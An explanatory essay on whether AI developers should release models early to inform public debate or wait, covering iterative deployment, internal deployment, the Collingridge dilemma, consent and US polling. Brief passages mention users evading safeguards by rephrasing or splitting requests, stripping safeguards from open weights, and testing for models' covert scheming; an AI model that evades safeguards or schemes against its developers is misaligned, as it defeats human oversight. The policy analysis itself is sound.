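# Releasing AI early to inform public debate, or waiting until it is safer

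## The choice between early release and waiting

A company that has trained a new artificial intelligence (AI) model has to decide who may use it, in what form and when. Some developers, especially OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, argue that the public should get new models early and in small steps, because people cannot form sound views on governing AI until they have used it (the experience argument). Opponents answer that releasing a model can do harm, some of it permanent, and that companies should hold it back until it is safer.

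The dispute goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months of 2019, weakest first, because it feared misuse. On November 30, 2022, the company opened ChatGPT to the public for free. In the launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT*, OpenAI (2022) called it the latest step in its "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in steps so that developers and society learn from each before the next. OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. It argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that is generally smarter than humans, gives people time to experience the technology's benefits and drawbacks for themselves and gives governments time to regulate. OpenAI had passed 1 billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more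 than 1 billion active users* (2026).

Those users do not have the strongest models. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they offer the public. According to the article, an Anthropic mathematician has used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The internal-public gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and the best model the public can use. It complicates the experience argument because the public gains no experience of a model that has not been released.

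### Forms of release

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Forms of release differ in who has a copy of that file and who may send inputs to the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, ranging from fully closed, where outsiders may not know the system exists, to fully open, where anyone can download the weights, training data and code.

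With a hosted product such as ChatGPT, the model's weights stay on servers that the company controls. Users send requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API) and receive only the answers. The company can therefore log and filter requests, ban abusers, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. However, users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts.

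A company that publishes the weights gives up most of those powers. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, study it and adapt it, for instance to a language that large companies neglect. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, where the developer can't see it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies on private machines. The same is true of leaked weights. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, but by Solaiman's account the weights leaked 12 days later.

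A company deploys a model publicly when it lets anyone use it, either as a hosted product or by downloading the weights. It can instead give access only to organizations it selects, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. It can also release a model broadly but restrict some of its capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026 OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Selecting users works best when the company hosts the model, because it can then revoke access. If selected users can download the weights, they can pass them on to others.

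A company can deploy an AI system internally without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Unlike a system still in development, it is already doing useful work. Employees often use versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and they may let a model change company code or launch training runs. Outsiders see little of this because internal use does not produce the usual signals (user complaints, independent research, press coverage). Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released. A company that uses such a system to automate its own research gains a lead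 over its rivals, and it may not want to share the system.

Staged release can apply to more than one of these forms. For GPT-2, the term meant publishing the weights of weaker versions first and looking for problems in the months between releases. The essay *Staged release* points out that the term has no precise definition for hosted models. A company might begin with a weaker version, with fewer users, or without some functions, such as fine-tuning (further training for a customer's own purposes). Staged release concerns the steps by which one model reaches the public, whereas iterative deployment concerns a succession of models.

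Release does not guarantee use, either. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a system from access to it, which also depends on computing resources and on how easily people can operate it. Anyone could download the full GPT-2 from November 2019, but running it took some technical skill, whereas ChatGPT required only a web browser. This difference may matter more to the experience argument than whether a model is formally open, since most people gain no experience from a model that only specialists can run.

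### Three kinds of waiting

"Waiting", like "release", is a loose term. It can mean delaying release, internal use or development, and a company can delay release without delaying the other two.

When a company delays releasing a model, its own staff go on using it while the public cannot. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a system called Model 2, which was apparently more powerful than its best product and which it had no plans to release. Staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

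Delaying internal use means keeping a finished model from employees as well as the public until it has passed some test. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a system for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the developers intended, before anyone inside the company uses it.

Delaying development means training the next model later, more slowly or not at all. Some of the insiders in Mills's article want companies to stop training new models entirely. Companies have described milder steps. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the most advanced developers might eventually need to agree to limit the growth in computing power used for new models.

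Delaying a model's release protects outsiders from its misuse but denies them experience with it, and it leaves the risks of internal use unchanged. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If training continues during the delay, the gap between internal and public models grows. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models also shape public ones, because companies use them to speed up the research that leads to the next product. Only a delay in development postpones the capability itself, and only at the companies that take part.

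### What "until it is safe" requires

Advice to wait until a model is safe means little without a standard that somebody can check. No model is safe in every respect, so a company that waited for complete safety would never release one. If a company doesn't state its standard, it can claim to have met it whenever a release suits the business. A usable standard has to specify the harm, the test, the passing result and who judges it. It also has to specify the form of release, since a model may be acceptable behind a company's filters but not as a download.

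In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. By September 1, the company had concluded that Astra did reach its "critical" threshold, but it announced a broad release anyway. OpenAI considered the release acceptable because of new safety practices and its decision to reserve the most powerful functions for trusted testers. Anthropic also applied its own standard to its own models, holding that the most capable ones required no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

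People have asked for a common release standard for years. In 2023, Solaiman found no overarching standard for responsible release and no body assigned to write one. That same month, OpenAI called for public standards on when a model is safe to release. In 2026, *Beyond the Binary*, a paper on open-weight models, still called for basing release decisions on concrete, testable criteria.

The choice is hard partly because tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risks in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Testing is less demanding if it only has to measure a release's "marginal risk", which is the risk that the release adds to what existing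 models and other technologies already pose. But small additions that are each acceptable alone can add up to a large one, which matters a good deal for iterative deployment because it consists of small additions by design.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The disagreement is a case of an older problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are or will be and still be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the consequences to justify it. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become, in his words, "costly and slow".

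Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become very hard. Collingridge attributed this to interdependence, since other technologies develop around the first and changing one means changing many. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political cause, which is that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it.

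Advocates of early release stress how hard it is to predict a technology's effects before people use it. OpenAI argued in a 2023 statement that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes "planning in a vacuum very difficult". If the effects appear only in use, a society that waits learns little. Advocates of waiting stress that once a billion people and their employers have arranged their lives around a product, they may understand it very well but be unable to do much about it. Policymakers face a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": early rules may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed.

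The effects of AI may be hard to predict before it is widely used and hard to control afterward. Anyone arguing for early release therefore has to show that society can still act on what it learns, and anyone arguing for waiting has to show how people will learn enough without general use.

Collingridge had little faith in prediction, so he advised making decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected easily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, highlight his related advice to keep several technical options open so that society never depends on just one. Iterative deployment provides the small steps and quick feedback he wanted, but he also wanted the steps to be reversible. Releasing a model's weights openly cannot be reversed. A company can in principle withdraw a hosted product by switching the model off, but it may be unwilling to do so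 once a billion customers use it.

His advice has a gap, which Croy identified. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and people can't judge how much to spend if they can't foresee the harms. Croy concluded that people can make partial predictions about most technologies before the effects are fully known, and should use them.

The record since 1980 partly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have often managed new technologies well when scientists already understood how they could cause harm, as with many pollutants. Layers of precaution kept aviation and nuclear power safe despite poor knowledge. Control has been less successful where the risks depend on how people respond to a technology, and where a single name covers many loosely related capabilities. The article puts AI in the last group.

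Some of AI's risks, though, are easier to foresee than others. Before release, a company can test whether a model finds security flaws, but it has no comparable test for how the model will affect schools, jobs or friendships. The case for learning through use is most plausible for these social effects.

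## The argument that people must use AI before they can judge it

OpenAI's leaders have argued for learning through use in similar terms since early 2023. That February, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would let people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted the same month that regulation would be critical but institutions needed time to work it out (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools*). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told Fast Company in 2023 that the company released its models so that people could learn to adapt to them "before they become extremely powerful".

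OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states the experience argument most plainly, claiming that iterative deployment had brought people into the conversation about AI "more effectively than if they hadn't had firsthand experience with these tools". Altman told a journalist from The Atlantic that OpenAI could instead have "just built this in our building here for five more years" and ended up with something jaw-dropping. *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?* (Andersen, 2023) reports that he thought the public would then have had no chance to prepare, and that he had no regrets about releasing ChatGPT.

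OpenAI added a theory to its case for deployment in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. If AGI arrived that way, developers could learn little from today's systems about the dangerous one. At best, they could practice for it by treating each system with more caution than it seemed to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. OpenAI now regards that caution as misplaced. It expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

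Altman has continued to make this argument in 2026. In February he told a summit in India that society needs to "contend with and use each successive new level of AI capability", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026). He repeated the point in April in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) and added that this "cannot be done in a vacuum".

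Altman often combines this argument with one about power. In an August interview covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else without a say. Wide access might prevent that even if using AI taught people nothing about how to govern it, so either argument can succeed even if the other fails.

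### The five premises

None of these statements sets out the experience argument step by step. To get from public ignorance to early release, it needs five premises:

1. Until people have used AI, they lack considered judgements about the rules for it, meaning views they hold after learning the relevant facts and hearing the opposing arguments.
2. Using AI supplies what they lack.
3. Society turns what people learn into rules while it can still correct its course.
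4. Early release does less harm than the learning is worth.
5. No safer route gives people the same knowledge.

The conclusion is that developers should release AI to the public early and in steps. It follows only if all five premises are true.

If people already have considered judgements about AI rules, there is no gap for release to fill. That is partly a matter for surveys.

Premise 2 is a separate claim, because people can use something for years without learning what matters about it. Motorists used leaded petrol for decades and learned very little about its effects, which scientists had to measure. The premise also assumes that experience with one model carries over to the next. OpenAI's 2025 account depends on this assumption, since it recommends learning from the current system only if progress is continuous. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)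 describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long-running tasks, saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured, and paused access. If the company's own tests missed these failures, people who had only chatted with earlier models could hardly have anticipated them.

Premise 3 runs into the Collingridge dilemma, because the lessons may come too late to act on.

OpenAI has always treated premise 4 as conditional. In 2023 it wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans. Its 2025 account lists what it might do instead, such as limiting a model to trusted users or releasing tools that the AI has developed rather than the AI itself. Altman has defended the trade-off in general terms. At the summit in India he said that sharing control means accepting that some things will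 go wrong so that one thing does not go "mega wrong". In October he said that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). In the October remark he was weighing the harms against all of AI's benefits, including cures and new businesses. Premise 4 is harder to satisfy because it weighs the harms against the value of the learning alone. If the other benefits are what justify a release, the experience argument adds nothing to the case for it.

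OpenAI's main support for premise 5 is its 2023 remark that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". That is surely true, but there are many options between a laboratory and a billion users. The experience argument is also about what the public learns. OpenAI said that its experience with the long-running model reinforced the value of iterative deployment, yet the lessons came from limited internal use. A developer can learn a lot about a model's faults that way, but the public learns nothing from it unless the developer publishes what it found.

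The premises on harm and on safer routes have to be weighed together, because general release should be compared with the best alternative. Suppose a trial with a few thousand volunteers gave the public nine tenths of the knowledge that general release would, with one tenth of the harm. General release would then be justified only if the last tenth of the knowledge outweighed the other nine tenths of the harm, which it might for a harmless product but not for a dangerous one.

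The argument depends on all five premises being true. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 percent sure that all five are true. The real figure is probably higher because the premises are not independent. People who trust society to adapt, for example, will tend to accept both premise 3 and premise 4. Even so, confidence in the whole argument has to be lower than confidence in its least certain premise.

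The premises may also all be true of a chatbot that writes mediocre essays but not of a model that finds flaws in banking software, so a developer has to make the argument again for each release. Even if the argument fails for a particular model, there may be other good reasons to release it.

### Strong, moderate and weak versions

People who say that the public needs experience of AI can mean different things. The strong version is that people cannot judge the rules for AI unless they have used it. The moderate version is that they can judge the rules without having used AI, but judge them better if they have. The weak version is that releasing AI makes people pay attention to it, whether or not they judge the rules any better afterward.

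How hard premise 5 is to defend depends largely on which version is meant. If people cannot judge AI without using it, then no briefing, film or citizens' panel can replace use, and a developer only has to ask how many people need to try the model and under what conditions. If use merely improves judgement, other things may improve it as much, and comparing them requires experiments rather than philosophy. The weak version requires the least of release, which only has to make people pay attention. An alarming accident or a good documentary can also do that, even if the audience never uses the model.

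OpenAI's statements mostly support the weaker claims. Its 2023 sentence about firsthand experience is moderate because it makes a comparison ("more effectively than"). In a TIME profile by Bajekal and Perrigo a year after ChatGPT's launch, Altman said that for many people 2023 was "the year that they started taking AI seriously". This is the weak version, and it probably has the most obvious evidence behind it, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been around for years without most people noticing. The claim that society cannot plan "in a vacuum" is closer to the strong version, but people who have not used a technology are not in a vacuum if they have test results, expert argument and the experience of others.

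So the company makes a moderate claim, but its recommendation would follow much more easily from the strong version. It therefore matters whether the strong version can be defended, even though few people state it outright.

### Transformative experience and competent judges

The best philosophical support for this argument comes from the American philosopher L. A. Paul, whose book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about personal choices, not AI policy. Paul starts from the standard theory of rational choice, under which a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

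This procedure fails for some experiences. A person who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, cannot learn the taste from a description. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because people can learn what it is like only by having it. Other experiences are personally transformative, because they change what someone cares about most. Having a first child is often both. Prospective parents do not know what it will be like for them, and their priorities will change once they have the child. They therefore cannot value the outcome in advance, as the theory requires. Asking other parents helps less than it seems to, because they can only report how it turned out for them.

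People who have never had a machine do most of their work, teach their children or listen to their troubles every night may be unable to imagine accurately what living with advanced AI would be like, and they may want different things after a year of it. On this view, voters who have never tried AI companions are guessing when they oppose or favor them.

John Stuart Mill's test for comparing pleasures also supports this argument. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone who knows both prefers. By that standard, people who have never used AI are not competent to compare life with it to life without it.

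Both arguments have some force, but neither is enough to justify early release. Paul's argument is about choices whose value depends on what the result is like for the chooser. Many questions about AI rules don't depend on that. People can decide that strangers should not have a model that can break into a hospital's computers without knowing what it is like to use one, because the patients' interests settle the matter and people already understand those interests. Paul's argument applies much better to AI companions, tutoring and the future of work.

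A more awkward problem is that the strong version secures premise 1 but undermines premise 4. If people cannot value a transformative experience beforehand, they have no grounds for saying that trying it is better than declining. Paul therefore does not conclude that they should have the experience, and suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become. In the same way, if nobody in a society can value life with advanced AI before living it, then nobody, including OpenAI, can show in advance that what people learn from a release will be worth the harm it does.

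Mill's test requires judges who know both ways of life, so a person who has grown up with AI and never worked or studied without it fails the test just as a non-user does. Mill also thought that people could lose their capacity for the higher pleasures by neglecting them, and their later preferences would then reflect that loss rather than which life was better. He never required everyone to be a judge, which is an argument for a trial in which a few thousand people live both ways and report to the rest.

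### Technologies that people judge without using

People have often formed sound views on other technologies they had never used, so the strong version of the argument is not true in general. Each of three cases shows something different about how they did so.

Almost everyone who has formed a view of nuclear weapons has done so without using one. In June 1945, a month before the first test explosion, a group of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck warned the American government that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. They reasoned from physics and politics, and an arms race followed. Most other people formed their views after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, from photographs, survivors' accounts and medical evidence, and by 1968 governments had negotiated a treaty to stop the weapons from spreading. A defender of the experience argument can fairly reply that the bombings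 were a form of experience, and that leaders might have been more reckless without them. But it was the victims' experience, which everyone else learned from secondhand, and the case also shows that a society can suffer great harm in learning this way.

People judged human reproductive cloning without any experience of it. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. By January 1998 the Council of Europe had opened for signature a protocol banning the cloning of human beings, and no one has ever verified the birth of a cloned person. Opponents relied partly on moral principle and partly on evidence from animals, since the Scottish team had needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb. The safety objection is harder to dismiss than the moral one, which someone could dismiss as a fear of the unfamiliar that would fade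 with use. The safety objection was a considered judgement based on good evidence, and getting better evidence would have meant experimenting on children.

Medicine is the most useful comparison, because regulators require that a drug be used before they judge it but keep that use small at first. A new drug goes to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds and often thousands, and officials who have not taken it themselves decide whether it may be sold. This process misses some harms. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Some of this could be learned only from wide use, but the result that led Merck to act came from a controlled trial. Patients cannot tell from their own experience whether a drug has raised their risk, even if they have a heart attack. If AI slightly weakens students' reasoning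 or makes some people lonelier, users will be in much the same position, and millions of them could use it happily for years without finding out.

The strong version is therefore false as a general claim, though something like it may still be true of questions about what it is like to live with AI day to day. The moderate version fits the comparison with drug regulation better, because regulators do learn from use, although most of that learning comes from a sample of people who agreed to take part.

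### Whether early release gives society more time

Some objections apply to the whole argument rather than to one premise. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, raised one on the day OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Can society adjust at the speed of artificial intelligence?*, Piper (2023) asked him about the view that AI companies should race forward because earlier releases give society longer to adjust. Karnofsky granted that this would make sense at some pace of progress, but said, "I don't really see how rushing forward is supposed to help here." He thought that AI might move too fast, because cautious users take a long time to adopt most technologies and governments take a long time to regulate them.

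The disagreement is about whether early release lengthens the time between people's first experience of AI and the arrival of systems powerful enough to transform society. Releasing a model 12 months sooner adds 12 months if the arrival date doesn't change. But if the release also prompts a rush of investment that brings the powerful systems forward by 18 months, society has six months less than it would have had.

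ChatGPT did set off such a rush. Within nine weeks it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and investors and large companies in the United States and China soon moved tens of billions of dollars into similar research, according to Andersen. Nobody can say by how many months this sped up AI development, since rivals were already working on language models. OpenAI had itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment.

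OpenAI can reply that a company could release its current model and train the next one slowly, which would give the public both experience and time. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a slower transition would be easier to make safe and that developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. The reply is logically sound, and it narrows Karnofsky's objection to fast development. But it only helps if developers slow down, and a successful release attracts money and competitors that make slowing down harder. Karnofsky preferred that society discuss what pace it wanted and agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown.

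Altman expressed a similar worry on The Tonight Show. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman admits AI might be moving too fast*, he said that no technology had ever spread so fast and that people needed time to adapt and give input, adding "you could imagine us getting that wrong".

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, described two schools of thought. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, people get a chance to adapt, and the usual tools of public policy should work. In the second, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI wrote that society may then struggle to adapt in the "normal way" and should not expect typical regulation to do much. Developers would probably have to work directly with the executive branches of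 several governments.

This is a large concession, because premise 3 describes the normal way of adapting, in which people use a technology, see what is wrong with it and press for rules. If the second school is right, that process is too slow for the systems that matter most, and the company that relies on the experience argument has said so. The same document also weakens premise 2, because it calls the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". People who use a powerful model only to draft emails learn little about what else it can do.

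The company has made similar statements more recently. In April 2026 Altman foresaw periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI still wants to keep building smarter AI. But society has to set a limit on capability before it has any experience of AI beyond that limit, and the strong version of the experience argument implies that nobody could make that decision well.

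### Consent

When a company releases an AI model so that society can learn from the results, it creates risks for many people who, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, never agreed to take part. Some of them never use the product, such as a person who receives a more convincing scam email. Teachers also had to deal with the effects of ChatGPT's release. New York City's public schools banned it in early January 2023, about five weeks after the launch, to prevent cheating, and teachers had to work out what to do in the middle of a school year.

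Andersen contrasts OpenAI's work with the Apollo program, in which voters had a say in both the aims and the execution. Altman told Andersen that in a properly functioning world, AI should be a project of governments too, but he went ahead without waiting for that to happen.

Defenders of early release reasonably answer that societies don't usually vote on new products, and nobody asked the public to approve the smartphone. People who dislike ChatGPT can decline to use it, and their representatives can pass laws against it. A company that builds powerful AI in secret for five years hasn't asked for permission either. With early release, people can at least see what is happening, which is how Altman sees the launch of ChatGPT.

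That answer would be enough if OpenAI offered its models simply as products. It is weaker when the justification for release is that society will learn from the harms as well as the benefits, because that treats release as an experiment. The strong version of the argument also raises a problem of consent. If people cannot judge AI before using it, they cannot give informed consent to its release, and the decision falls to whoever owns the model. Volunteers in medical trials do not know what a new drug will do to them, but they can agree to the procedure, which includes an ethics board, a limit on the number of participants and a right to leave. The public could likewise authorize a procedure for releasing AI, through a legislature or a regulator, without knowing what each model will do. Altman has endorsed the general idea, writing that key decisions about AI should not be made only by AI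 laboratories. Applied to release, this would mean that someone outside the company could block a model's release.

### The developer's interest

OpenAI makes money when people use its models, and their conversations help train later versions of ChatGPT. Fast Company treated this data collection as a central part of Murati's strategy. The experience argument justifies early release as public education, but OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to release early anyway. The Decoder made a similar complaint about Altman's 2026 principles, which it said present a choice between AI controlled by a few companies and AI controlled by the people. Because the principles leave out a market with many competing providers, it argued, OpenAI can remain a central supplier while calling itself a force for decentralization.

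The motive of the person making this argument is not evidence against any of its five premises. Waiting can also be profitable for a company that uses its best model privately to get ahead. The commercial interest matters for premise 4 because, before a release, the developer has most of the evidence about possible harm and decides how much harm is acceptable.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized the 2025 safety document, arguing that it subtly tips the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That standard would favor release in most cases, because evidence about a new model is rarely incontrovertible until people have used it.

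In 2023 OpenAI answered the worry about self-interest by pointing to its structure. It had capped shareholders' returns so that profit would not tempt it to deploy something catastrophic, and a nonprofit governed the company and could override its commercial interests. Altman also told Andersen that he was unwilling to take the company public. But OpenAI dropped the cap in a 2025 restructuring, although the nonprofit kept formal control, and by February 2026 it was exploring a stock market listing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

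Altman's more recent answer is about how OpenAI should act. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that this would require a sacrifice. OpenAI made some of that sacrifice when it slowed the release of Astra, but the company itself decided when to end the delay.

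## Whether people have views on AI rules before they use it

Premise 1 of the experience argument is that people who have not used AI lack considered judgements about the rules for it. People who have never used a chatbot will readily tell a pollster whether the government should regulate AI, but their answers can be guesses made on the spot. An opinion is stable if the person would give it again a month later, even if the question were worded differently. A stable opinion is not always a considered judgement, since someone can oppose nuclear power for forty years without hearing the case for it. So premise 1 may still be true even if non-users have stable opinions about AI rules.

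### Non-attitudes

The American political scientist Philip Converse argued in a 1964 essay that many survey answers are little better than guesses. University of Michigan researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On that question, so many people switched sides between interviews, often more than once, that Converse thought only a minority had a real view and the rest answered as if at random. He called such answers "non-attitudes". Ordinary polls can easily miss them because people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out, so the totals hardly change.

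The most direct way to detect non-attitudes is to ask the same people twice. Pollsters can also vary the wording. In an American experiment published in 1941, 54 percent of respondents would "forbid" public speeches against democracy but 75 percent would not "allow" them, although the two answers mean the same thing. "Don't know" answers are another sign, if the survey offers that option. Without it, many people will choose an answer anyway. Around 1980, researchers in Cincinnati asked residents about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

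People can have an opinion and still give unstable answers. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that much of the instability Converse found came from vague questions. Polls about AI have this problem, since a question about "artificial intelligence" may make a person think of a spam filter in one interview and an autonomous weapon in the next.

### Opinion before most people had used a chatbot

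In 2018, when few Americans had knowingly used anything like a chatbot, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked a representative sample whether they supported the development of AI. Jones (2026) quotes the results in *Support for AI Development*: 41 percent supported it, 22 percent opposed it, 28 percent were neutral and 10 percent did not know. More than a third expressed no leaning. Jones then asked a similar question every week from 2020 to 2022, and in 82 weeks the average never fell below the midpoint of his seven-point scale. He surveyed different people each week, so the results can't show whether individuals' views also held steady.

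These questions were about developing AI, not about rules for it. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization, ran an early poll on rules in March 2023. Kacholia reports in *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* that 55 percent of voters had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT and only 10 percent had heard "a lot". After voters were given a short description of what it could do and which industries it might affect, 56 percent wanted the United States to slow AI progress, even if it meant somewhat less growth and competitiveness. Supporters of a new federal agency for AI outnumbered opponents by 35 percentage points, and 79 percent supported requiring companies to release the data used to train influential models.

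Most of these voters had just learned that the product existed, so their answers could easily be non-attitudes. People also tend to agree with proposals an interviewer puts to them, which inflates figures like the 79 percent. But the voters may have been applying views they already held about large companies, jobs and new technology rather than guessing. Converse looked for such connections between a person's beliefs because random answers don't produce them.

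Two other surveys from 2023 found such connections. In the United States, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who saw AI as risky or trusted the government were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. In Germany, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. This is evidence that many people had real opinions about AI rules within a year of ChatGPT's launch, though not that they had thought them through, since a person can distrust technology companies without knowing anything about AI.

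### How opinion changed as use spread

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The 2021 wording was slightly different. The percentages below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and the survey dates come from the Pew Research Center's tables (2026).

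| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

The one large jump in concern about AI came before most people had used the technology. The December 2022 survey took place two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and over the next eight months the share of people who were mainly concerned rose by 14 points. Many of them must have had little or no experience with chatbots, judging by what Data for Progress found halfway through that period. Since then the share has stayed between 50 and 52 percent, while use has spread quickly. The share of Americans who never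 use AI in everyday life fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that by early 2026 about half of adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily.

Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots, and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. These trends can't show whether using AI makes young people worry. The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has also risen, from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent now. News about layoffs could worry them whether or not they use a chatbot, and the same job market could push them to use one. Among older adults, concern might have fallen partly because people got used to AI. Separating these causes requires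 experiments that assign some people to use AI and others not to.

Jones has tracked the timing in more detail. Since April 2024 he has surveyed 11 new people a day, asking how far they agree that they "support further development of artificial intelligence". He had 8,551 answers by the end of May 2026, scored from −3 to +3. Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days of the survey and 0.46 over the last 30. It rose until around April 2025, then fell by almost a point a year. Jones calls the turning point speculative, and his respondents take online surveys for pay, so they are probably more comfortable with computers than most people. There is also reason to doubt that using AI drives the trend. Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress, and Jones suggests that support for a powerful technology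 may depend on whose party is in power.

In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast, according to a survey by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats were more likely to agree (76 percent) than Republicans (54 percent). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 percent of adults thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

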